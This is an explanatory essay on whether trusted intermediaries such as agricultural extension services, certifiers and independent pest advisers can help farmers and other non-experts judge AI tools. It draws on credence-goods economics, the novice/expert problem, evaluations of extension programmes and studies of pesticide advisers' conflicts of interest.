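# Can trusted intermediary institutions help non-experts judge whether AI systems are safe to adopt?

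## Why non-experts need help judging AI, and what an intermediary does

Farms, small clinics, small firms and public agencies are adopting AI systems they cannot test. An adopter here is a person or organisation deciding whether to use an AI system that someone else made, without the expertise to test it (AI policy documents say "deployer"). An intermediary stands between a product's maker and its adopter, and informs, advises, tests or certifies. Farming, medicine and accounting have long had intermediaries. Whether they could do the same for AI depends on what adopters need to know but can't find out alone.

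Suppose a vegetable grower sees yellow spots on her cucumber leaves and asks a chatbot which spray to use. Farmers often ask whether AI can tell them which spray to use, according to Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?* (2026). The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learned from text and answers questions in ordinary language. The chatbot names a fungicide, a rate per acre, an interval between sprays and how many days to wait before picking.

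She can check some of that against the label. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) licenses pesticides in the United States, and its *Introduction to Pesticide Labels* states that "the label is the law". The label specifies who may use the product, where, how, how much and how often. Washington State University lists what this makes illegal, including applying more per acre than the label allows, leaving less time between applications, and shortening the preharvest interval, the minimum number of days between the last spray and harvest. So a grower who has the container can catch advice that would be illegal to follow. But she can't tell whether the chatbot identified the spots correctly or whether this fungicide still works on that disease in her county, and the wording won't help her, because a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one.

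She may also stop checking. In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer surnamed Wu, in Chuzhou in eastern China, asked an AI app how to clear his sesame of weeds and insects. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) that the app's plan included fomesafen, a soybean herbicide that kills broadleaf plants such as sesame. Wu lost 150 mu of seedlings, about ten hectares, overnight. He was half sceptical of the app at first, but after more than a year of good answers he followed it completely. A nearby pesticide shop and a farm technician could identify the mistake, as could the app itself when Wu went back and asked what had gone wrong.

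### Four questions inside "safe to adopt"

Wu had never noticed the small print at the top of his chat warning that AI output may contain errors and needs checking. When he complained about the wrong answer, customer service explained that the software had no knowledge base of its own and pieced answers together from public web pages. They said they would look for the page behind the error and log his loss. "Safe to adopt" covers at least four questions, which need different kinds of people to answer them.

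A local adviser can largely check whether an AI tool's answers are right for a particular use and place. She can ask it questions about her district's crops and diseases that she already knows the answers to, and check its replies. Educators at Penn State Extension have done this and found some answers potentially harmful under local conditions.

What happens to the user's data and who is liable for bad advice depend on terms of service, contracts and the law, so knowledge of agronomy doesn't help answer these questions. An adviser can read the terms and tell farmers what they are giving away. A lawyer would have to judge whether Wu has a claim against the company, but one legal opinion could serve every farmer in the region who uses the same app.

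An adviser can also test how the system fails and whether the user would notice. She can leave out the name of the crop, ask about a minor one, or put the same question twice in different words, and see whether the tool asks for more detail or confidently gives a wrong answer. She will usually miss rare failures. If a fault turns up once in a thousand answers, a tester who tries fifty questions has about a 5% chance of seeing it. Finding it reliably takes thousands of automated trials and someone who knows how to design them.

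An AI system's underlying model may have hidden faults. It may have learned from unrepresentative data, or it may behave badly only in conditions that no tester has tried. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people choose among AI systems of unknown quality, includes some bad systems that score as well on measured accuracy as the good ones, because their weakness lies in the data and shows only when circumstances change. A farm adviser has no way to check for such faults, so specialists need to do it, preferably with access to the model itself.

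### Credence goods and the novice's problem

Economists have studied purchases like this for half a century. The buyer of an experience good, such as wine, learns its quality by using it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using it. In car repair, the standard example, the customer can see that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new engine he paid for or a small adjustment. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss finding on surgery that suggests how much expertise protects a buyer. The average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

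The grower is in much the same position as the car owner. If her cucumbers recover, she doesn't know whether they would have recovered anyway, or whether a cheaper product would have worked. Wu did find out within a day, so the worst errors do get noticed. Milder ones, such as a wasted spray or a slightly smaller harvest, can continue unnoticed for years.

The theory of credence goods doesn't fit AI perfectly, and the difference affects what an intermediary has to do. The theory is mostly about an expert who knows what the customer needs and profits from hiding it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately set aside experts who differ in their ability to diagnose. A chatbot vendor, however, may have nothing to hide. The company behind Wu's app had to search for the source of its own bad advice. One classic remedy is to separate doctors from pharmacies so that nobody profits from the drugs they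 prescribe. That removes a motive for bad advice, but it doesn't help when the seller lacks knowledge too. If nobody has tested a tool on sesame, even an honest vendor can't tell buyers how well it handles it.

So the grower needs someone who knows more than she does, and she has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree and has no opinion of her own in the field that she could use to choose between them. She can hardly work the question out for herself. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply arguing that philosophers should give the problem up, grants that this route is extremely unpromising. Goldman instead considers five kinds of evidence about the experts: their arguments, the number of other experts who agree with them, their credentials and third-party ratings,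 their interests, and their track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited use to a novice because they consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which an outsider cannot check. A novice can at least notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other never does. Goldman adds that quick and polished replies are weak evidence of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without superior knowledge. The same caution applies to chatbots, whose replies are typically quick and polished.

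A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong, so a disciple who would agree either way adds none. A grower who consults three chatbots should worry about this, because models that learned from many of the same web pages are likely to share mistakes. In *When experts disagree*, Coady says the principle behind Goldman's argument is false in general, though he agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea.

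Interests are easier for an outsider to discover, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a comparison of studies on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

He puts most hope in track records. People who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Wu relied on this kind of evidence, and it misled him. Track records are a safer guide to people than to chatbots. An agronomist who has been right about fertiliser for a year probably also knows what kills sesame, because the same training covers both. It is much less clear that a chatbot that answers common questions well will also answer uncommon ones well, and a single farmer sees too few uncommon questions to find out.

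Goldman ends by asking what "communicational intermediaries" might replace blind trust with justified trust. The grower must then decide whether to trust the intermediary, but this is an easier problem. A body that advises thousands of farmers over decades builds up a record that many people can see, and the grower can usually find out who pays for it.

### Five jobs for an intermediary

For farmers, the obvious intermediary is agricultural extension, the mostly public services that bring them research-based advice. Universities run these services in the United States, and agriculture ministries run them in many other countries. Their field advisers, called extension agents or extension officers, know the local crops and often the farmers. Penn State Extension has local educators and regional production guides for vegetables and tree fruit. Input suppliers, the companies that make or sell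 seed, fertiliser, pesticide or machinery to farmers, may know just as much. The shop near Wu's fields knew about fomesafen, but a shop also earns money from what its customers spray.

An extension service, or any other intermediary, could do several different jobs for growers who use a farm chatbot. The one that takes the fewest resources is teaching growers how to phrase a question and check the answer against the label, which leaves the judgement with the grower. An agent can go further and advise a particular grower on whether a particular tool suits her farm. The intermediary can also test the tool on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and publish the scores. One round of testing serves every user of the tool, at least until the vendor changes the underlying model. Or an agent can check individual answers before the farmer acts on them, which would have saved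 Wu's sesame but takes staff time for every question.

The last job is to certify, which means stating formally that a product or organisation met a published standard at the time of the examination. The evidence may come from an audit, which is an examination against stated criteria by someone who did not build or run the system. Certification and auditing are both part of assurance, the wider work of gathering and checking evidence so that others can rely on a claim. An adopter needs to read only the word "certified", which makes a certificate both convenient and risky. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that certifiers could be incompetent, captured by the industry they certify, or fail to do anything useful, and cites TRUSTe, a company that certified the privacy practices of websites, as a notable case.

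### Four tests, and what a pass is worth

Four things determine whether an intermediary helps, whatever its job: competence (whether it can judge the system), independence (whether it has no stake in the result), capacity (whether it can serve everyone who needs it), and uptake (whether adopters act on its judgement).

How much a reviewer's pass helps a grower depends on how well the reviewer detects unsafe tools, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 tools on the market are unsafe, so a grower who picks one at random has a 20% chance of getting an unsafe tool. A reviewer examines them all, rejecting 70% of the unsafe tools and mistakenly rejecting 10% of the safe ones. That leaves 60 unsafe and 720 safe tools with a pass, and a grower who picks at random from these has a 7.7% chance of getting an unsafe one. If the reviewer rejected only 20% of the unsafe tools, 160 of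 them would pass along with the 720 safe ones, and her risk would be 18%, only slightly lower than with no review.

In general, if *u* is the share of unsafe tools, *b* the chance that an unsafe tool passes and *g* the chance that a safe one does, then

P(unsafe | pass) = *ub* / (*ub* + (1 − *u*)*g*).

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which Erlei and colleagues use to work out what an accuracy badge on an AI system is worth. A pass multiplies the odds that a tool is unsafe by *b*/*g*, the chance that an unsafe tool passes divided by the chance that a safe one does. The ratio is 0.3/0.9, or one third, for the better reviewer, and 0.8/0.9, which barely changes the odds, for the worse one. The remaining risk also depends on how many tools are unsafe before review. If half were unsafe, a pass from the better reviewer would still leave a 25% risk.

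An adopter can't easily tell the two reviewers apart, since both publish a list and one passes 78% of tools while the other passes 88%. She also can't tell why the worse one is worse. A reviewer who finds faults but keeps quiet because vendors pay for the reviews will produce the same list as one who never finds them, so independence has to be tested separately. Capacity also matters. If the better reviewer gets through only 100 of the 1,000 tools, a grower whose tool is among the other 900 is back at the original 20%.

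People may not act on a judgement even when it is sound. The small print in Wu's app, for example, was correct. In *Beyond the model*, an article for the agricultural research network CGIAR, Kpodo (2026) notes that tests of AI models often ignore usability, language and trust, which determine whether a farmer uses an advisory service.

Erlei and colleagues had 330 people make 30 decisions each, judging skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could decide alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants who saw only the systems' names improved little, even though they learned after each decision whether it had been correct. Others saw an accuracy badge on every good system and a third of the bad ones. The badge helped them avoid bad systems, with large gains when three or six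 of the ten were bad and smaller gains when nine were. With nine bad systems, three of them carried the badge, so only one in four badged systems was good.

A last group of 30 people faced that same market of nine bad systems, with free, complete and truthful information about each on screen. They avoided the bad systems, but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to a system that was right nine times in ten, and earned around a fifth less than if they had delegated every decision. The stakes were about ten US cents a decision and the systems were simulations, so these figures may not carry over to a farm or a clinic.

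## What evaluations of agricultural extension found

*Agricultural Extension* (Anderson and Feder, 2004), a review for a World Bank journal, reports that international agencies financed some $10 billion of public extension projects, which advise farmers, over five decades. The studies below mostly measure whether farmers took up practices that agronomists already recommended, such as spacing maize correctly. None of them tested whether an extension agent can tell a good new product from a bad one, so they are good evidence on capacity and uptake but only indirect evidence on competence.

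### How the main models work

In the traditional model, an agriculture ministry posts agents to rural districts, where they visit farms, run demonstrations and speak at public meetings. The ministry pays them, so farmers get the advice for free.

Training and Visit, which the World Bank promoted in more than 70 countries between 1975 and 1995, put extension services on a strict timetable. Every two weeks, agents attended a training session on the next fortnight's messages, then visited selected "contact farmers" on fixed days. The contact farmers were supposed to teach their neighbours, so an agent who could see 80 farmers in a fortnight would reach 800 if each taught nine others. Agents did no other work, specialists within the service dealt with the technical problems they brought back, and researchers met extension staff once a season. Supervisors could check whether agents visited the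 right farms on the right days, but could not check whether their advice was good.

A Farmer Field School teaches a group of 20 to 25 farmers over one growing season, in nine to twelve half-day sessions. The first schools taught rice growers in Asia to look at the pests and helpful insects in a field before deciding what to do about them. The farmers run their own small experiments, and some later train others. Field schools aim to improve farmers' own judgement, which is closer to what a chatbot user needs than the instructions farmers receive under Training and Visit.

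Under fee-for-service extension, a small group of farmers hires an adviser, often with the help of a government voucher. The group chooses the topic and can stop paying if the advice is useless. Anderson and Feder think this largely solves the accountability problem, but they warn that poorer farmers may buy too little advice because they are less able to judge beforehand what it is worth. Advice is also partly a credence good, meaning that its quality can be hard to judge even after it has been used.

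Phones make each contact much cheaper. Grovermann (2026) ran a randomised trial of a programme in Mali's Sikasso region that used interactive voice recordings to teach composting, mulching, intercropping and pest management. Farmers didn't need internet access or the ability to read to use it. But nobody sees a farmer's field when the advice is recorded, and a service can easily send out messages without hearing anything back. 3ie, an organisation that promotes and collects impact evaluations, reports in *Improving how farmers receive agricultural information in Kenya* that evaluation findings led the state agricultural research organisation to review its text messages and field days so that farmers would take a more active part.

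### Why extension often disappoints

The first reason Anderson and Feder give is that farmers in poor countries are numerous and scattered, many can't read, and their needs vary with soil, altitude and how much money they have. An extension agent can meet only a few of them, and tends to pick larger, better-off farmers who can offer something in return and are likely to do well. Their neighbours are less inclined to copy them because their own farming conditions are different.

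Managers also find it hard to judge what an agent has achieved, because harvests depend on rain, prices and credit as well as on advice. They instead count what they can see, such as staff numbers and money spent, which gives agents little reason to improve their advice or even to make the visits. Only farmers can easily see how good the advice is, and they usually have no say over the agent. Some agents spend their time on better-paid work, including promoting inputs for a commission. Ministries also give agents other duties, such as collecting statistics and handling loan paperwork, which are easier to supervise than advice.

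Politicians get little credit for a service whose results nobody can see, so they give it little money. When the budget shrinks, the ministry still has to pay salaries, so it cuts spending on vehicles and field visits. The advice gets worse because agents hear less from farmers. Even a sound recommendation may be worth little if the seed doesn't arrive or the crop price falls, and agents control neither.

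Agents in most developing countries also depend on separate research institutes for what they teach. Researchers at these institutes earn recognition from other scientists and have little reason to work on the problems that agents bring them. The institutes and the extension services often compete for the same budget. The United States is different because its extension service is part of the university system.

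Training and Visit partly addressed the problems of supervision and extra duties, but it cost 25–40% more than the systems it replaced. Most of the new structures collapsed, typically after the World Bank stopped paying for them. A study in the Indian state of Haryana found higher yields three years after the start, while studies in Pakistan and Kenya found no significant effect over longer periods. In *Agricultural Advisory Services*, a later background paper for the Bank, Anderson (2007) says the most regrettable part of the story was the Bank's slowness to admit that the model didn't suit many countries.

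Yet many economists have found that extension pays. Anderson and Feder cite a meta-analysis of 289 studies of agricultural research and extension, in which the median rate of return on extension spending was 58%. They advise caution about such figures, because the data are often poor and it is hard to separate the effect of advice from everything else that affects a farm. In Kenya, better data completely changed the result.

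### Training and Visit in Kenya

The World Bank introduced Training and Visit in two Kenyan districts in 1982 and then financed it through two national projects until 1998. The first project quickly extended it to about 90% of the country's arable land. Agents were to see 10–15% of farmers every two weeks and start with simple, cheap improvements to a few important crops.

In *Agricultural Extension*, a study for the Bank's evaluation department, Gautam (2000) relied on a 1997 survey of households previously surveyed in 1982 and 1990. An institute at a Kenyan university did the interviews, to keep them separate from both the extension service and the Bank. The system had spread across the country within about three years, leaving no comparable region without it, so Gautam followed the same places over time and looked at whether areas with more agents per farm did better.

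Agents met farmers far less often than the plan required. Only 22% of contact farmers saw an agent at least once a month. Only about 7% of contact farmers and 2% of all farmers had regular monthly meetings on their own or a neighbour's land, as the design intended. Most farmers met agents at public meetings and similar gatherings, as they had before the projects began. Only 31% of the other farmers knew of a contact farmer in their neighbourhood, so advice had little chance of spreading from contact farmers to the rest.

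An unplanned break in project funding, which lasted almost a year in 1996, provided a further test. About 60% of contact farmers and 88% of other farmers noticed no change in the service. The ministry may have found other money to keep the visits going, but Gautam thinks it more likely that agents had visited so rarely that few people noticed their absence.

The survey also asked about 13 recommendations, from simple ones such as when to plant to complex ones such as how much fertiliser to add to a growing crop. Awareness of the simple ones was high, but it had already been high in 1982. Awareness of the complex ones was much lower, and this pattern barely changed in 15 years. Contact farmers knew about as much as everyone else. Agents had kept teaching mostly simple lessons about maize, although personal visits are an expensive way to teach these and are most useful for complicated advice.

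Fewer than a quarter of farmers had ever tried any of the recommendations on complex practices. But more than 80% of those who knew about a complex practice had adopted it, and Gautam concludes that lack of information was the main obstacle. This may overstate the role of information, because a farmer who can afford fertiliser has more reason to find out how to use it.

Average farm productivity rose by 28% between 1982 and 1997, but it is hard to attribute much of that rise to extension agents. The largest gains came in districts that had started out less productive, while the ministry had concentrated its staff in the more productive ones, so a simple comparison would even suggest that agents did harm. After adjusting for each area's starting yields, Gautam found no statistically significant effect of extension on production. Agents may well have helped poorer areas catch up, but the data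 couldn't show it. An earlier World Bank study, using only the 1990 survey, had estimated very high returns. Gautam found that this estimate depended heavily on how one adjusted for regional differences, and that correcting some data errors weakened it further. The Bank's Africa staff disputed the evaluation department's rating of the first project.

The cost is less in doubt. Spending per farm household more than tripled, from $3.92 in 1982 to $13.29, both in 1991 dollars. Most farmers wanted advice and said they would pay for it. On average they offered 60 shillings a visit, a day's wage for a farm worker, but most wanted a visit less than once every three months. Over a year, they would pay well below what the government was spending on them.

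Kenya's older extension service had been much more successful with hybrid maize. From 1965 it promoted the new seed through demonstrations and field days, and by 1977 half of smallholders were growing it. Those agents had something new and valuable to show farmers, but by the 1990s their successors had so few new messages that training sessions and field visits had become repetitive. Anderson and Feder make the general point that extension usually has its greatest effect when a technology is new and few farmers know about it. This is encouraging for advice about AI, provided someone has worked out what to tell farmers.

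### Getting farmers to teach each other

The contact farmer was the weak point in Kenya, but an evaluation after the fact can't easily show whether contact farmers knew too little or knew enough and didn't pass it on. *Seeing is believing* (Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu, 2017) used an experiment in Mozambique to separate these explanations. Every village in the experiment had contact farmers and the same extension network. In randomly chosen villages, the contact farmers also attended a three-day central training course on a new technique, so they no longer had to rely on what an agent told them.

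The course greatly increased adoption among the contact farmers but had little effect on other farmers. An earlier version of the paper by Kondylis and colleagues reports one exception, in which men who were not contact farmers took up a technique that they thought would save labour, with an "effect size of 75 percent".

BenYishay and Mobarak (2013), in *Communicating with Farmers through Social Networks*, tried paying for the second link. They worked with Malawi's agriculture ministry in 168 villages. Depending on the district, they promoted either pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold water, or a method of making compost. In 25 villages the government extension officer taught the practice. In 50 the officer trained one "lead farmer", an educated and respected person who could afford to experiment. In 45 the officer trained five "peer farmers", whose circumstances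 were closer to the average. The other 48 villages received no information about either practice. Half of the communicators in each group could earn a reward, worth up to about $80 per village, if they raised other farmers' average knowledge score by 20 percentage points in the first year and the share using the practice by 20 points in the second.

J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, gives the increases in adoption where communicators could earn the reward:

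| Who taught the practice | Pit planting | Composting |
|---|---|---|
| Extension officer | no increase | 12.6 points |
| One lead farmer | 7 points | 27.5 points |
| Five peer farmers | 14 points | 39.1 points |

These figures are percentage points above the rate in villages that got no information, where almost nobody used pit planting. Without rewards, all three kinds of communicator achieved less. Peer farmers who were offered no reward made little effort to learn the technique themselves, and 39% of them held a demonstration or other activity. When promised a packet of legume seed, 81% did. Rewards did not change how much effort officers and lead farmers put in.

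Five people can reach more neighbours than one, so some of the peer farmers' advantage may come from their number. BenYishay and Mobarak argue that similarity matters more, because the most persuasive peer farmers had farms closest in size to their neighbours' and used similar inputs. A poor farmer can reasonably doubt that what worked for the richest man in the village will work for her.

The evidence on Farmer Field Schools is more favourable, at least for people who attend. In *Farmer Field Schools for Improving Farming Practices and Farmer Outcomes*, Waddington, Snilstveit and colleagues (2014) collected 92 impact evaluations but judged only 15 good enough to support conclusions about policy. On average, participants had yields 13% higher and profits 19% higher than comparison farmers, and those in schools that taught pest management used 17% less pesticide. The results varied a lot from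 place to place.

Yet 3ie, summarising the same review, reports no evidence of positive effects from large, longer-running programmes, partly because organisers struggled to find and train suitable teachers. Neighbours who didn't attend gained nothing either. A farmer can tell a neighbour when to plant, but it is much harder to pass on a season's practice in judging the condition of a field.

### How many farmers an agent serves

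*Grounding AI in practice*, an International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) article by Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju, reports that the usual recommendation is one extension worker for about 500 farmers, but that many countries have closer to one for 5,000. A worker who makes four farm visits a day, 200 days a year, could visit each of 500 farmers more than once a year, but would need more than six years to visit each of 5,000. Malawi was between these two ratios at the time of the trial. More than half of its field posts were vacant in 2009, and the average officer was responsible for about 2,450 households.

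Extension services reach many more farmers through group meetings and radio. Davis, Babu and Ragasa report in *Agricultural Extension*, a study of services in five countries, that 54% of Malawian households surveyed in 2016 and 2018 said they had received extension services in the previous year. Farmers consistently rated the advice as useful, but it had limited effect on which technologies they adopted. In Ethiopia, by contrast, access to extension significantly increased the use of improved seed and fertiliser between 2004 and 2014, so a large public service can change what farmers do.

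In March 2025, IFPRI researchers held focus groups with about 30 field officers from seven African countries to learn how an AI adviser might talk with farmers better. The officers said they greet people, ask about the family, drink tea, and sometimes pray or dance with farmers at meetings. They ask many questions because a farmer's first description of a problem often leaves out what matters. They dress and speak more formally with elders, and often approach a woman farmer together with her husband or send a female colleague.

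Davis and colleagues conclude that AI can support officers but can't fully replace them, partly because farmers trust people who know their circumstances. The account relies on officers' descriptions of their own work and includes no farmers' views of it, but the point about trust fits the Malawian result that farmers listen to people like themselves. It also suggests that officers would have an advantage in judging a chatbot, because they know which details farmers leave out and can ask it the incomplete questions that farmers will ask.

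### What would carry over to judging AI

The shortage of agents matters far more for checking a chatbot's individual answers than for testing the chatbot once. If each of an agent's 5,000 farmers asks ten questions a year and the agent spends five minutes checking each answer, the checking takes more than 4,000 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. If the extension service tests the chatbot once and publishes the result, the amount of work is the same for 500 farmers as for 5,000.

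The results of advice about AI would probably be even harder to attribute than those of advice about crops. A farmer who follows good planting advice can see how her maize grows, but if an agent persuades her not to use a bad chatbot, there is no visible result, and neither she nor the ministry knows what the advice was worth. A service that already has trouble defending its budget would find this work no easier to defend, and agents who already process loan forms would have another duty.

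Weak links to research would also make it harder for extension agents to advise on AI tools. According to Davis, Babu and Ragasa, fewer than half of the world's roughly one million agents have more than a two- or three-year diploma. They would depend on specialists to find an AI tool's rarer faults. Yet many extension services struggle to get answers even from agronomists, and may have no contact with people who test AI models. Kenyan agents ran short of new advice. With AI tools, advice would go out of date whenever a vendor changed its model, and someone would have to test the new version before agents could say anything useful about it.

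The Kenyan survey also suggests which advice would reach farmers. "Check the rate against the label" is as simple as a planting date. It is harder to explain that a tool is reliable on maize but not on sesame, and that it does worse if the user doesn't name the crop, so farmers may not pass that on to each other. They may well pass on the chatbot itself, since it saves effort. In Mozambique, the one technique that spread widely among other men seemed to save labour.

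All of these programmes treated adoption as success, which is reasonable for a practice like composting. For an AI tool, the right advice will sometimes be not to use it. If a ministry rewarded advisers for raising the share of farmers who use a chatbot by 20 points, as the Malawian trial did with pit planting, advisers would have a reason to promote the chatbot even to farmers who should not use it. The ministry could instead reward advisers for what farmers know, as the trial did in its first year. It could, for instance, test whether farmers can spot a wrong answer from the chatbot.

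### Variety trials

Extension services also test products, although the evaluations above don't cover this work. In the United States, universities and their extension services run variety trials, in which they grow competing commercial seeds side by side. They plant each variety in several randomly placed plots, so that a patch of good soil doesn't favour one of them, and repeat the trial at several sites. They publish the yields, so a farmer can look up the results from the site most like her own land. Seed companies often pay a fee to enter a variety, but the university grows the crop and weighs the harvest.

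Much of this could work for farm chatbots. A university could put the same questions to every product, have agronomists mark the answers without knowing which product gave them, and publish the scores by crop and region. Choosing the questions would be harder than weighing grain, because a chatbot can do well on average and still recommend a herbicide that kills the crop. A seed variety also changes little between seasons, whereas a vendor can change the model behind a chatbot overnight, and the university might not find out until its published scores were wrong.

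## Pest advisers who also sell pesticides, and France's attempt to separate the two

Universities that run variety trials usually have no stake in which company's seed does best, but pest advice often comes from people with a stake in what the farmer buys. In California, the largest group of licensed pest control advisers works for agricultural chemical retailers. They check farmers' fields for insects, disease and weeds at no charge, then recommend what to spray. Their employers make money on the chemicals, and the advisers earn commission on top of their salaries.

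The worry is that these advisers recommend too much pesticide. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer (2026), in *Conflicts of interest, risk aversion, and pesticide use in California agriculture*, call this the conflict of interest hypothesis. It predicts that farmers with sales advisers will use more of everything the retailer sells, including weedkillers and growth regulators as well as insecticides. It also predicts that they will use more of the expensive products still under patent, if those products bring larger commissions. The idea has shaped policy documents in California and at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. California legislators tried and failed to separate advising from selling in 1971, and France separated them in 2021.

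Farmers who ask a supplier about an AI tool may have the same worry. Researchers in three countries have tested whether this matters for pesticide advice, and their results disagree.

### Switzerland and Denmark

The spotted-wing drosophila, a fruit fly that recently arrived in Switzerland, damages cherries, plums, berries and wine grapes. Growers can put up nets, keep the orchard clean and adjust the harvest, or they can spray insecticide. No single method works completely. David Wuepper, Nikolaus Roleff and Robert Finger of ETH Zurich, a public university, used surveys of 733 non-organic farms from 2016 to 2018, in which growers reported what they did about the fly and where they got their information. Growers could name public sources (such as the cantons' extension services), companies that make or sell pesticides, or both.

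*Public and Private Extension Influence Pest-Control Strategies*, the researchers' own summary in Agrarforschung Schweiz, reports that growers who used public advice were 9–10% more likely to use prevention, and those who used company advice were 8–9% more likely to use synthetic insecticides. The summary gives no baseline rates and doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points. They probably are, since regressions on yes-or-no choices usually report points. If half of growers would have sprayed anyway, an increase of nine points would raise the share to 59%, while a 9% relative increase would raise it only to 54.5%.

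The study adjusted for differences between the farms, such as size and specialisation. According to the abstract, reprinted by the food research platform TABLE, unmeasured factors are unlikely to explain the result. Some doubt remains because growers had to seek out public advice, for example by attending an event or subscribing to a newsletter, and those who already preferred nets had more reason to do so. Public advisers may also see reducing insecticide use as part of their job. If so, they would recommend nets more often than company advisers even if the company advisers earned nothing from sales.

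For *Are independent agricultural advisors more oriented towards recommending reduced pesticide use*, Pedersen, Nielsen and colleagues (2019) contacted all 540 advisers in Denmark and received 227 valid survey responses. Advisers rated how often they recommended lower doses, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Independent advisers averaged 4.3, and those who worked for companies that sell pesticides averaged 3.9, a statistically significant difference.

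The researchers then looked for explanations other than money, such as whether the two groups served farmers who wanted different things, or disagreed about the environmental risks of pesticides or the purpose of spraying. They found small differences at most, and suggest that economic incentives may be the cause. This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on whether they considered all the plausible alternatives. The answers are also self-reported, and more than half of the advisers gave no usable answer. We can't tell from a gap of 0.4 on a five-point scale whether one group's clients sprayed more than the other's, or by how much.

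The paper probably grew out of a project on advisers and pesticide reduction that Pedersen led from 2010 to 2013. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency funded the project, according to Aarhus University.

### Ten years of spray records in California

California has much better records. Farmers there have had to report their pesticide applications since 1990, and since late 2011 county offices have entered pesticide permits in a shared database with a field for the adviser's name. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer combined the two sets of records for 2012 to 2021. The database often left out the adviser's employer, so they searched company websites, LinkedIn, trade magazines and obituaries to find it.

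The final dataset has 592,069 "crop-years", each representing one crop in one field in one year, and covers more than 200 crops. Sales advisers worked on 349,072 of these. Independent advisers, who charge a flat fee per hectare and sell no chemicals, worked on 165,577. The rest had advisers on the farm's own staff or farmers who held the licence themselves, and some farms used more than one kind of adviser.

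A field of strawberries can receive many times as much pesticide as a field of hay, so a simple average would mostly reflect which crops each group advised on. The authors instead modelled the logarithm of pesticide use:

log₁₀(use) = adviser type + crop + county + year + field size + farm size + organic or not + farmer

On this scale, a coefficient of *b* for an adviser type multiplies expected use by 10^*b*, whatever the crop. A coefficient of 0.01, for example, means about 2.3% more pesticide. The paper applies the model to the number of applications, the weight of product and the weight of active ingredient.

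Farmers with sales advisers used slightly less pesticide than those with independent advisers, mainly because they used less against plant diseases. They also used fewer of the expensive patented products. Repeating the comparison on all three measures for each of the ten most common crops gave 30 results. Clients of independent advisers used more pesticide in 11, clients of sales advisers used more in 3, and there was no clear difference in the other 16.

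Only one result fits the conflict of interest hypothesis. According to the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Drivers of Agricultural Pesticide Use in California*, farmers with sales advisers used a higher number of adjuvants (additives that help a spray spread or stick) per application. The number was 8.4% higher, but the weight of adjuvant wasn't higher.

Earlier studies had mixed results. In 1975, researchers found that Californian citrus and cotton growers with sales advisers spent twice as much on pesticides as those with independent ones, although the two groups seemed to be converging. Later surveys of almond and cotton growers found no significant difference, and studies of pest clinics in China found little or none.

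Advisers and retailers gave Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer several reasons why commission might matter so little. Commission depends on the profit from a sale, and profit margins are small on pesticides, though larger on adjuvants, especially the retailers' own brands. Advisers also earn more by gaining clients than by selling more to each one, and a client who suspects overselling can leave. Farmers know about the commissions and sometimes turn down a recommendation. These explanations are plausible, but they come from people whose business the study examined.

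The California Department of Pesticide Regulation funded the study. A pesticide regulator has no obvious interest in clearing pesticide retailers, so the funding gives little reason to doubt the result. A bigger problem is that farmers chose their own advisers. Surveys suggest that farmers who rely heavily on pesticides tend to choose sales advisers, which should have made sales advisers look worse. The paper calls it all the more remarkable that they didn't. But selection could also have made sales advisers look better, because a farmer with a serious pest problem might decide that free advice isn't enough and pay for an independent adviser.

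*When Evidence Replaces Assumptions*, an article in the trade magazine West Coast Nut, welcomed the study as an answer to years of accusations from activist groups. The data can't fully clear the industry, because they don't show how much pesticide the crops needed. If both kinds of adviser recommended 20% too much, the comparison would show no difference between them.

The three studies also measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues asked advisers about doses, the Swiss study used growers' reports of how they dealt with one pest, and the Californian records cover all spraying. The Swiss study compared companies with public services, while Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer left out government advisers and compared two kinds of private adviser who compete for the same clients. That competition may keep sales advisers honest, or make independent advisers behave more like them.

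The fly was also new to the Swiss growers, whereas most Californian growers have dealt with their usual pests for years and can tell when a recommendation looks excessive. Sellers may have more influence when buyers know less. If so, the Swiss result is the better guide to AI tools, which are new to almost every farmer. None of the studies compared new pests with familiar ones, so this is only a guess.

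### Fear of blame

Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer also tested a rival explanation for heavy pesticide use, which they call the risk aversion hypothesis. Insects and plant diseases can be hard to spot at first and then spread quickly enough to ruin a crop. Weeds grow more slowly and in plain sight, so an adviser who misses them can usually still act later. Advisers who fear an outbreak should therefore recommend more insecticide and fungicide but no extra weedkiller, while those who want commission should recommend more of all three.

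Advisers on a farm's own staff fitted the first pattern. Farms that employed them used much more pesticide against insects and diseases than other farms did, and less against weeds than the clients of sales or independent advisers. Staff advisers earn no commission, but they have only one employer. People in the industry told the researchers that a staff adviser blamed for an outbreak can lose her job, while other advisers would lose one client among several.

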